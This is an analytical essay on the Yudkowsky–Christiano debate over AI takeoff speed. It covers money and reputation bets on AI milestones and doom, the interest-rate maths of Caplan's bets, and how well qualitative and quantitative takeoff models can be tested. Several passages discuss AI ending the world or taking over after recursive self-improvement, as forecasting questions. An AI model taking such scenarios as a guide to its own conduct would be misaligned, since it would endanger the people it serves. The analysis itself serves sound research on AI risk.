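But Yudkowsky expected new methods as important as the transformer to keep breaking trends, while Christiano expected such breaks to become smaller and rarer. They could have bet on a batch of cases to test this disagreement, as Christiano suggested. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of five independent surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%. If none happened, the result would favor Christiano's forecasts by log₂(0.95⁵/0.8⁵) = 1.24 bits. Their shared habit of extending trends does not explain why they never drew up such a batch.

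### Collecting before the end

Some proposals failed because Yudkowsky had no way to win them in time. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet on 10% growth in world output in a chat they published, and Christiano pointed out that "you don't get to win until doom". He wanted a way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier. Yudkowsky saw some small value in having Christiano declare him right six months before the end. Christiano said that he cared a lot about those six months, but expected the truth to be fairly obvious by then without a bet. Yudkowsky was less confident that other people would notice.

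The economist Bryan Caplan had already made a bet with Yudkowsky that avoids part of this problem, because the person who expects to survive pays first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" (Caplan 2017).

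It is tempting to read the 2:1 repayment as a sign that Yudkowsky gave doom at least a 50% chance. That would be right if money in 2030 were worth as much to him as money in 2017. He would receive $100 for certain and repay $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is his probability of doom, so he would break even at p = 50%. But anyone who borrows for 13 years expects to pay interest. At a real interest rate r (the rate after inflation), a promise of $200 in 13 years is worth 200/(1 + r)¹³ today, and the break-even probability becomes

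p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $189 over the period. Yudkowsky would then need to give doom only about a 6% chance for the deal to be worth taking. The table also shows a bet on similar terms that Caplan made in 2026, treating it as lasting four years:

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
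| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | none needed | 27% |

The 2017 terms amounted to a loan at 5.5% interest after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 10% should have accepted them even if they were certain that the world would survive. If Caplan's other safe investments paid 1% after inflation, he should have made the bet as long as he put the chance of doom below about 43%. Both men could therefore have expected to profit even if they agreed that AI posed no danger. Caplan saw this, and described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

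In a comment on the post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky might fail to pay even if the world survived. If Caplan put the chance of that at 20%, his expected return would fall from 5.5% a year to about 3.7%.

Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, on AlphaGo and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that the bet would put Caplan's remarkable luck to work for the survival of humanity.

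The 2026 bet is better evidence of belief because interest has less time to build up. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Greg Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Someone able to borrow at 5% would accept only if they put the chance of doom at nearly 40% or more. Caplan also thinks people who seriously fear AI should borrow massively to enjoy their last years, but says he has never met anyone who claims to be doing so.

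Borrowing on such terms is harder than the taunt suggests. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that Colbourn had already taken, with a deadline at the end of 2027. In the discussion, one participant could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Another argued that someone who wanted money for PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development, would do better to donate it directly than to lock up twice that amount as security for a bet. A cautious lender will want security, but the borrower then cannot use money that was supposed to be available before the predicted catastrophe.

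Paying Yudkowsky in advance also does nothing for his reputation if he wins, because nobody will be alive to credit him. Caplan can claim credit in 2030 if the world survives.

Either result would also provide little evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky wins if AI destroys the world, whether the preceding decade's growth was spectacular or ordinary. A prepaid bet on Christiano's four-year doubling would test a claim about takeoff, but it has no deadline. Nobody could set a fair repayment without knowing whether the loan would last five years or fifty.

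### Money and ability

Christiano wanted to bet on revenue, investment and output, because they measure how much people care about a technology. Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP felt "pretty alien" to him, and suspected that talk about it hid an important disagreement. He had not tried to become an expert on investment in chip companies, and had little reason to bet on it against someone who followed the subject.

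Christiano eventually concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop anyone from coming out of nowhere with an AI that earned a lot of money, even if someone could do so with an AI that ended the world. This removed most of the differences that would have been easy to specify, because money was Christiano's only general measure of an advance's importance.

Technical measures did not solve the problem. In the discussion that Alexander describes, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI trends, noted that the GPT models had mostly followed an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Gwern Branwen answered that people can't infer from a particular score which abilities will come with it. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose score starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. The AI is useless at 80, but a year later,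 at 79, it can take over the world. One person could call this progress gradual and another could call it sudden.

Yudkowsky called the argument from smooth measures a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth line and then expect the abilities that matter to improve smoothly too. Christiano replied that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, spending or any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky was free to propose something else. If Yudkowsky could not propose anything, Christiano was sceptical.

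Christiano's reply is fair, but he had foreseen how such a bet might go wrong. He worried that none of the measures people were tracking would jump, and that Yudkowsky would point to a new use of AI that nobody had considered. Yudkowsky would see it as a small version of a world-ending AI appearing from nowhere, and Christiano would say it was not very valuable. They could have avoided this dispute only by naming the new use in advance, which would have been hard because nobody had thought of it yet.

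### The work of writing a rule

Even when the two men agreed on what to measure, they had trouble writing a rule for settling the bet. Yudkowsky once tried to make this easier with a hypothetical case, in which DeepMind released a superb translation program in 2023 and its researchers showed that it could match the previous best results with a twelfth of the training compute.

Yudkowsky could make up any facts he liked about a hypothetical DeepMind translation program, and there was still room to argue about the result. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translator would be by the time the program appeared, whether the program was expensive, and whether it improved only on long texts, which perhaps nobody else was working on. Yudkowsky noted that a critic could also object if DeepMind compared its program with a year-old rival system.

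A small difference in probability rarely justifies this much work. The two men's final Olympiad probabilities were 8% and 16%. If they had bet at odds implying a 12% probability, with a total stake of €100, Yudkowsky would have put up €12 and Christiano €88, and each would have expected to gain €4. If each had spent five hours on the terms and valued his time at €50 an hour, the total stake would have had to exceed €6,250 before either expected to come out ahead. Christiano would have had to risk about €5,500 of it.

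A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to write because the contest already had a date and a marking scheme, and a public challenge offered terms to borrow. The proposed bet on innovations worth as much as a fourfold increase in compute had none of these. Yudkowsky and Christiano clearly disagreed about it, and it could have been settled before any AI catastrophe. They discussed it for most of an afternoon, and then Christiano said they should follow up another time. The best explanation for this failure is the difficulty of writing a rule to settle the bet.

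Yudkowsky thought they were trying to bet too early. He wanted to start from the last days before the end, where their expectations really differed, and work backwards to earlier events that would seem to fit one man's view better than the other's, which led him to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a sensible way to look for disagreements, but it tends to produce events that "sound like" a theory and still need probabilities and deadlines.

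### Avoiding exposure, or asking too much

Less charitably, some critics said that Yudkowsky was unwilling to bet, that his theory did not affect what he expected to see from month to month, and that he deserved no credit for spending hours appearing to look for a bet. His defenders answered that he had never claimed to know the path of AI in detail. They argued that since Christiano claimed progress would be smooth, he should list what smooth progress would look like, and Yudkowsky could bet against the list as a whole.

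Yudkowsky's history does not suggest a general fear of betting. He had lost thousands of dollars betting in 2016 and told people about it. He also named several events, such as a $10 trillion investment in one model, and noted that they could support Christiano's view but not his own. He argued that Christiano therefore owed him a little in return, and Christiano responded by naming several signs that would count against his own view.

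On the other hand, nobody could have scored the bet his defenders proposed without probabilities from Yudkowsky, and he seldom gave any without prompting.

Christiano said he had offered to bet on anything largely because he was frustrated at hearing Yudkowsky say that reality kept surprising people like Christiano. Yudkowsky then softened his complaint, saying only that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it fit the past badly. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should still be able to name some future cases where it would fail.

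Christiano had the stronger argument here. Someone who says that a rival method keeps failing is making a claim about ordinary events, even if a theory about the end of the world need not predict next year's software sales. Yudkowsky was not necessarily evading a test. He turned down several bets because he had no opinion on the question, which is a good reason not to bet but also a reason not to claim victory afterwards.

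### Bets on when AI will arrive

People who disagree about when AI will reach some level have found it easier to bet. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the Olympiad, a training run on hardware worth $1 billion, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one would happen by 2026. They also offered a bet with a 2030 deadline, in which the other side would risk $3 for every $1 it could win.

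Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett later called the bet a bad one even for someone who expected general AI to take a long time, because trends on some of the benchmarks already suggested that AI would succeed. He was surprised that more people had not accepted it.

The bet required very detailed terms. The robot had to take less than 120% of the average human time, with an error rate below 1%, and if the two sides disagreed, they would email the first author of the research. Barnett wrote that finding good concrete bets on AI timelines was "really damn hard". But he and Besiroglu offered everyone the same terms, so they did not have to negotiate each definition with an opponent.

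The comments under their post show that bets about dates can still depend on views about takeoff. One reader objected that an AI could rule every country without being able to wash dishes. The original post's author imagined an AI that was brilliant at software engineering but understood the physical world little better than the systems of 2022. Barnett said he would be baffled if general AI were close while machines still could not drive well or unload a dishwasher. He also saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy, so he could expect several milestones soon without expecting general AI soon. Someone who expected a fast takeoff might see the same milestones as the last warning before general AI.

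Other bettors saved work by using existing rules or tests to settle their bets. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a wager with Michael Vassar, takes most of its conditions from a Metaculus question, drops the open-source requirement, and names the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that general AI will arrive within five years, and leaves the decision to Metaculus. At those odds, the person making the offer needs to be at least 91% confident. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan agreed to test an AI on his own midterm exams by January 2029.

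A bet on the shape of takeoff is harder to settle than a bet on when AI will arrive, though it is not much harder to word. Metaculus had a question based on Christiano's definition, and Alexander reported in 2022 that forecasters gave Christiano's side about 69%. A bet on arrival has a fixed end date, and if AI has not arrived by then, the person who expected it sooner loses. A bet on whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling stays open until one of them happens.

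Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky is closer to the subject of takeoff because it concerns how much AI will change the economy. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even at a probability of one in six, assuming money would be worth the same to him whether he wins or loses. Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, whereas growth of 3% a year would raise it by about 80%.

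Karnofsky and Caplan avoided writing many detailed terms by agreeing that Caplan would judge the result. He promised to count unusual production that official figures might leave out, such as AI systems building things in outer space. This required a lot of trust, but it let them bet on "extremely crazy" changes without first listing every form those changes might take. They still did not bet on the speed of takeoff, since Karnofsky could win after two decades of rapid growth or after one extraordinary year.

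### Other ways to settle the argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation rather than money on their Olympiad bet, which avoided interest rates and credit risk but left spectators to decide what the stakes were worth. Vassar raised this problem when he asked how winning such bets could change people's minds. Yudkowsky wanted people to commit to a view beforehand so that they would notice being surprised, and he wrote down what he would learn from losing. If AI did not come close to a gold medal, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that AI was limited more by search methods than by computing power.

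Long-term bets for charity have their own costs. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes a service that charges $50 per prediction and invests the stakes until the bet ends, but gives half of the growth to the foundation that runs the service. If the investments grew at 6% a year and the foundation took half of each year's gain, $1,000 would become about $1,800 after 20 years instead of $3,200.

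Betting against superforecasters would not have required an opponent with a rival theory. Yudkowsky said that Christiano could earn credibility with him by beating them, because that would show that Christiano's style of reasoning worked at all. He would not promise to take the superforecasters' side, since they had been wrong about AlphaGo and Christiano knew the field. Even so, Christiano's probabilities could have been compared with their published ones to calculate a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky also considered letting Christiano and Shulman choose the investments in his $6,000 retirement account, so that he would have to notice if their reasoning produced amazing results.

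The least demanding suggestion was for both men to describe how they imagined the next five years. Yudkowsky thought that even rough pictures would be a lot of progress, because people could later try to work out who had sounded right. Rough pictures leave plenty of room for hindsight, but they are easy to produce, and some included numbers. Christiano, for example, gave a starting figure and a rate of growth when he guessed at the income from Codex. Nobody bet against his guess, but anyone can compare it with what coding assistants went on to earn.

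## Whether a qualitative takeoff model can be tested before takeoff

Christiano's guess about Codex could be compared with events because it contained numbers. Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff contains few numbers, and he often said it allowed several outcomes without saying how likely he thought each was.

### Permitting and predicting

A model permits an event if it assigns the event more than a negligible probability. When a permitted event happens, it is evidence for the model only if a rival model assigned it a lower probability.

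Suppose the trend-extrapolation view gives a 90% chance that progress in some field will be smooth next year, and the causal-model view gives 50%. A smooth year is then log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits of evidence for the trend view, and a jump is log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.3 bits for the causal view, so it takes nearly three smooth years to cancel out one jump. If the trend view's figures are correct, the evidence for it grows by about 0.53 bits a year on average. Getting from even odds to 100:1 would take about twelve and a half years in one field, or about two years in six unrelated fields. If both views give a 90% chance, the results can't distinguish between them, however many years pass.

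A permissive model can still lose to a bolder one, but only if someone has written down its probabilities. For example, the permissive model might give 10% to each of ten possible outcomes, while the bolder model gives 70% to one outcome and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Under logarithmic scoring, the bolder model scores 2.8 bits higher than the permissive one if its most likely outcome happens, and 1.6 bits lower if any other does.

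Yudkowsky seldom wrote down his predictions. In a September 2021 conversation published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, he and Ngo discussed what his model ruled out. It mainly excluded AI reaching a certain level and staying there for ten years while companies perfected the technology and its effects became visible in GDP. It ruled out little that a laboratory might demonstrate. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, suggested that Yudkowsky was confident AI would not pass slowly through a stage between GPT-3 and dangerous, goal-directed systems. Yudkowsky replied, "that's... allowed?", so his model apparently did not rule out a slow passage either.

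A change Yudkowsky made to the transcript shows how much the wording matters. He had said he expected general AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". Suppose "expect" meant 70%, the softer wording meant 20%, and a sceptic said 5%. If the cars came first, Yudkowsky would score 1.7 bits worse than the sceptic with the original wording and 0.25 bits worse with the new one. Waymo has since carried millions of passengers, though he presumably meant something more widespread than taxis in a few cities.

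Other statements he made could more easily be proved wrong. He said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using AI that could dramatically raise world output. He also did not think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries that were identical down to their cells without the world ending. He thought the important ability was inventing a whole engineering discipline in a field where no detailed simulation can be run with modest computing power. If an AI did that and life went on, it would be strong evidence against his view. World output is growing at about 3% a year, so it is not clear that the five years have begun.

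*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* accepts that nobody can observe the central prediction of Yudkowsky's theory coming true, but argues that his theory is improbable because rival theories have already predicted AI much better. This argument works only for events that were less likely under his theory than under its rivals. His 2008 estimate that a mind could run on a desktop computer is one such case, but there are not many. In a second conversation, posted in 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before general AI arrived. None came to mind, and Yudkowsky said his model did not lead him to expect to know such things.

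### The argument over expected utility

Ngo thought this was a warning sign. In the 2021 conversation he argued that Yudkowsky had once relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement and was now doing the same with another powerful abstraction. Yudkowsky answered that his argument about self-improvement had been correct but about the wrong subject, because developers first found they could progress rapidly simply by using thousands of chips. He compared this to a company that worries about scaling its app to a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. Ngo replied that the original argument had depended on an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. Nobody can check such a premise by studying the theory, however good it is.

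The new abstraction was expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it, and acts accordingly. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to work roughly like this, which was a large part of why he thought it would be dangerous. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme as evidence, since evolution had trained humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. When Ngo asked again for predictions, Yudkowsky said that the theory made plenty, but that people already knew them. For example, it predicts that someone whom a regulation stops from making money will look for a way round it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He imagined a sceptic dismissing that prediction as common sense, and thought the sceptic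 had forgotten that without evolution, animals would have no reason to want sex more than they wanted to roll down hills.

Ngo agreed that a theory gains some support from fitting known facts, but thought that people easily overestimate how much. He expected a deep theory to have applications that nobody had thought of. Probability theory, for example, led to the central limit theorem, which explains why the averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed too easy to him.

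One reader offered a better example. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A, but doing both at once wastes energy. Utility theory predicts that the cell will suppress one reaction. More generally, biologists should be able to assign a value to every chemical in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction that reduces the total value. This is a real advance prediction that a laboratory could test, but the result would not show how quickly an AI can improve itself.

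Yudkowsky's best argument was that there are only two major examples of processes with general problem-solving power, natural selection and humans, and people have to reason from them as best they can. Someone lost in a forest works out which way is probably north and starts walking, though with less confidence than if they had a map, instead of waiting for a theory of forests backed by controlled experiments. He also accused his critics of a double standard. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* explains at some length why its theory need not fit the rise of humans, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from that theory.

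Ngo's best argument was that a theory may appear to fit the known facts only because someone has derived its consequences wrongly, and that advance predictions are the most reliable way to detect this error. He later gave the example of applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Trying to make a forecast with this comparison shows its weakness, though it sounds convincing at first because money flows and markets can be turbulent.

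Ngo had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky was right that people can learn from old facts, but the forest example only justifies acting on a guess. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unforeseen development would save humanity, Yudkowsky put it below 10%, although he said this was largely because people were too unprepared to take advantage of one. Yudkowsky also used Ngo's standard himself in the second conversation, when he called GPT-3 some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it.

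### When old facts count

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting new data supports a theory more than fitting data already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought that the order of events made no difference in itself. In his view, people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason makes the theory stronger.

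Patrick Maher's coin example shows why it can still matter whether a prediction came before the evidence. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory and the same evidence, but most people would trust only the second about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works. A good forecasting record in AI would likewise be evidence about the forecaster's method, even if the forecasts had little to do with takeoff.

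But a theory built from known facts can sometimes get full support from them. Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false theory would be unlikely to pass it. If someone calculates a class's average exam score from the students' results, those same results fully support the answer, because a wrong average would not fit them. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about the sceptic who dismisses evolutionary psychology.

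His main historical evidence for a fast takeoff is the rise of humans. But AI could still improve gradually if developers seek out general ability in a way that evolution did not. Humans would have risen just as they did in either case, so their history is not a severe test of his claim about AI.

John Worrall identified a related problem. Data used to set a number that a theory leaves open do not support the theory's core idea. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern it makes after passing through two slits, but only if they already accept that light is a wave, so the calculation does not support the wave theory itself. In Yudkowsky's theory, the strength of the feedback is an open number, like k in a nuclear reactor. Someone who already thinks AI will develop much as humans did can infer a high value from the human case, but Christiano disputed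 that it will. Hanson's growth curves have the same weakness, except in his test, which fitted them to data from before 1900 and projected the next century.

### How long an AI would need on its own

Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs for takeoff would halve every year. He and his colleagues discussed plotting that time for an AI working without human help, which could separate the two views before takeoff. At that rate, an AI that needed 1,000 years would come about nine years before one that needed two.

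All three agreed that GPT-3 would never get there, however long it ran. Cotra concluded that the graph starts at infinity for both men, but that they disagree about what happens next. Yudkowsky expected it to drop to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large one and then shrink. Christiano thought this was probably their main disagreement. The graph is a good test because its first finite value would be informative even if nobody had predicted when it would appear.

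This is hard to measure. Christiano noted that building an AI to improve itself slowly would be a big engineering project that nobody would take on, because the result would be useless. Researchers also can't watch an AI for a century, so they would have to run one for a few weeks and extrapolate, which assumes that no threshold lies ahead. Cotra preferred a quantity that is easier to imagine but no easier to measure, the cost of building a system that could take off within a fixed time. She guessed at quadrillions of dollars in 2021.

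### The speed of AI research

Christiano's other milestone is easier to observe. In the earlier chat that he and Yudkowsky published, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at further AI research. He imagined AI's output doubling about once a year until AI took over most of the research, after which doublings would take six months, then three, and so on. Those later doublings add up to only one year, so even Christiano expected the last stage to go quickly, and he thought the warning would come in the years before it.

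Yudkowsky asked what would count as fulfilling Christiano's prediction. If a simple AI program helped to design a chip that let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two, he wondered whether slow journal editors would prevent the prediction from coming true. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including every real bottleneck, so he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always held it back. He added that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. A small speed-up is therefore reassuring only if people are already using AI as much as they can.

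Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. He felt that progress was faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but could not say what had been faster. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. He later asked whether any measure of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would capture the change in quality that people felt. Carl Shulman, in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, sided with Christiano, pointing out that measures such as game ratings and benchmark errors had changed quite continuously.

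Yudkowsky's doubt is reasonable if the graph is supposed to show intelligence. But a measure that doesn't capture intelligence can still test two theories if they imply different probabilities for how it will change. The greater obstacle to a test was that Yudkowsky had few expectations about such measures.

A company could publish the share of research tasks its AI completes without help. That share would not measure how much the AI speeds up research, because researchers choose which tasks to give it and have to check the results.

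A simple calculation still shows why the last few percentage points could matter most. If AI did a share s of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If AI instead had to complete ten steps in a row by itself, with a chance s of completing each, it would succeed with probability s¹⁰:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed-up with people doing the rest | Chance of completing ten steps alone |
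|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | almost zero |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 times | 35% |
| 99% | 100 times | 90% |

Ngo's general argument against sudden change was that people will do whatever AI cannot yet do. He thought that humans, by contrast, had changed suddenly when they developed culture because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill gaps in something like this way, and used it to explain why AI would have little effect on GDP until it could bypass the human economy. The table gives some support to both. The speed-up with human help passes through every intermediate value, while the chance of success without people stays negligible for a long time and then rises steeply.

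Measuring the actual speed-up requires a comparison with people who are not using AI. METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in 2025, with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about 2026, but it shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

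Christiano predicted a measurable speed-up before AI could do the research alone. Yudkowsky's model also allowed for one, so seeing it would be evidence for Christiano's view only to the extent that Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did.

### Prototypes and products

Yudkowsky expected a research prototype to end the world, so the gap between what laboratories have and what they sell should matter to him. That gap also affected the argument about Codex. When he said that the previous coding assistant had been useless, he was comparing Codex with products already on sale, not with OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes, so progress that looked sudden to customers could have looked gradual to the company's staff.

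The gap between a laboratory and its customers depends on the rate of progress as well as the length of the delay. A laboratory that keeps a model private for six months is ahead by a factor of 1.4 if AI's abilities double every year, and by a factor of 64 if they double every month. Both views imply that the gap will widen during takeoff. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know whether the gap had widened before research sped up, for example because a laboratory had kept a discovery secret.

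Outsiders see this gap only when a company chooses to reveal it. Anthropic, for example, described what an unreleased version of Claude could do in mathematics, and OpenAI won its Olympiad gold with an experimental model. Regular reports of internal test results, with the date each model first achieved them, would be more useful than occasional announcements.

Shulman also expected the weaknesses that stop AI from fully automating AI research to cause trouble in other industries, to varying degrees. If so, AI might sell modestly outside AI research only because it was not yet reliable enough to work alone anywhere, so modest sales would not show that a laboratory was hiding something much better.

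### Takeoff models with numbers

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that mathematics could not predict the course of a hard takeoff. Several researchers have since tried. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". It estimates how long effective compute will take to grow from the amount needed for AI to do 20% of human work to the amount needed for AI to do all of it. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms along the way.

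The size of that gap largely determines how long takeoff lasts. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years before counting any help from AI. If the gap is threefold, it lasts less than six months. In Davidson's terms, Yudkowsky expects a small gap. The model can therefore represent both views, but deciding between them requires data on how much more effective compute the later tasks need.

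Newer models concentrate on algorithms, because a laboratory can improve them without waiting for new factories. Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), use a quantity r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and its speed is proportional to the efficiency of its software. Each doubling then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before:

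- At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows down.
- At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- At r = 2, each takes 29% less time. If the first took three months, all the later ones would be over within another seven or so, unless progress hit a physical limit first.

Here r has a threshold at 1, much as k does in a reactor, but researchers can estimate r from past progress. Davidson and Houlden considered values from 0.4, at which progress peters out, to 3.6, at which it explodes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released a model that also separates writing code from choosing which experiments are worth running, since an AI might master coding well before it can choose experiments well.

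These models would probably make the same forecasts today even if Yudkowsky were right. Their inputs come from research that people have done, mostly with weaker AI, and he claims that the relationship will change once AI passes a threshold. A modeller can allow for this by including some runs in which r suddenly increases, but cannot tell from past data how many runs should include that increase.

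However, the later measurements could differ. In these models, research usually speeds up twofold before it speeds up tenfold, and people could bet on the time between the two. Suppose a modeller gives an 80% chance that it will be at least six months, and someone with Yudkowsky's view gives 40%. A gap of six months or more would be one bit of evidence for the modeller's view, and a shorter gap would be 1.6 bits for Yudkowsky's. The bet could be settled while the winner could still collect, if a laboratory had agreed beforehand on how to measure the speed-up and was willing to publish the result.

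Such a test could also give a different result from Christiano's test based on world output. In 2021 he described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, in which AI could fully replace human researchers before any AI had physically affected the economy. He called this unlikely but coherent. Something close to it may happen if AI takes only a year or two to replace human researchers. Research would speed up step by step, as Christiano expected, but world output would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first.
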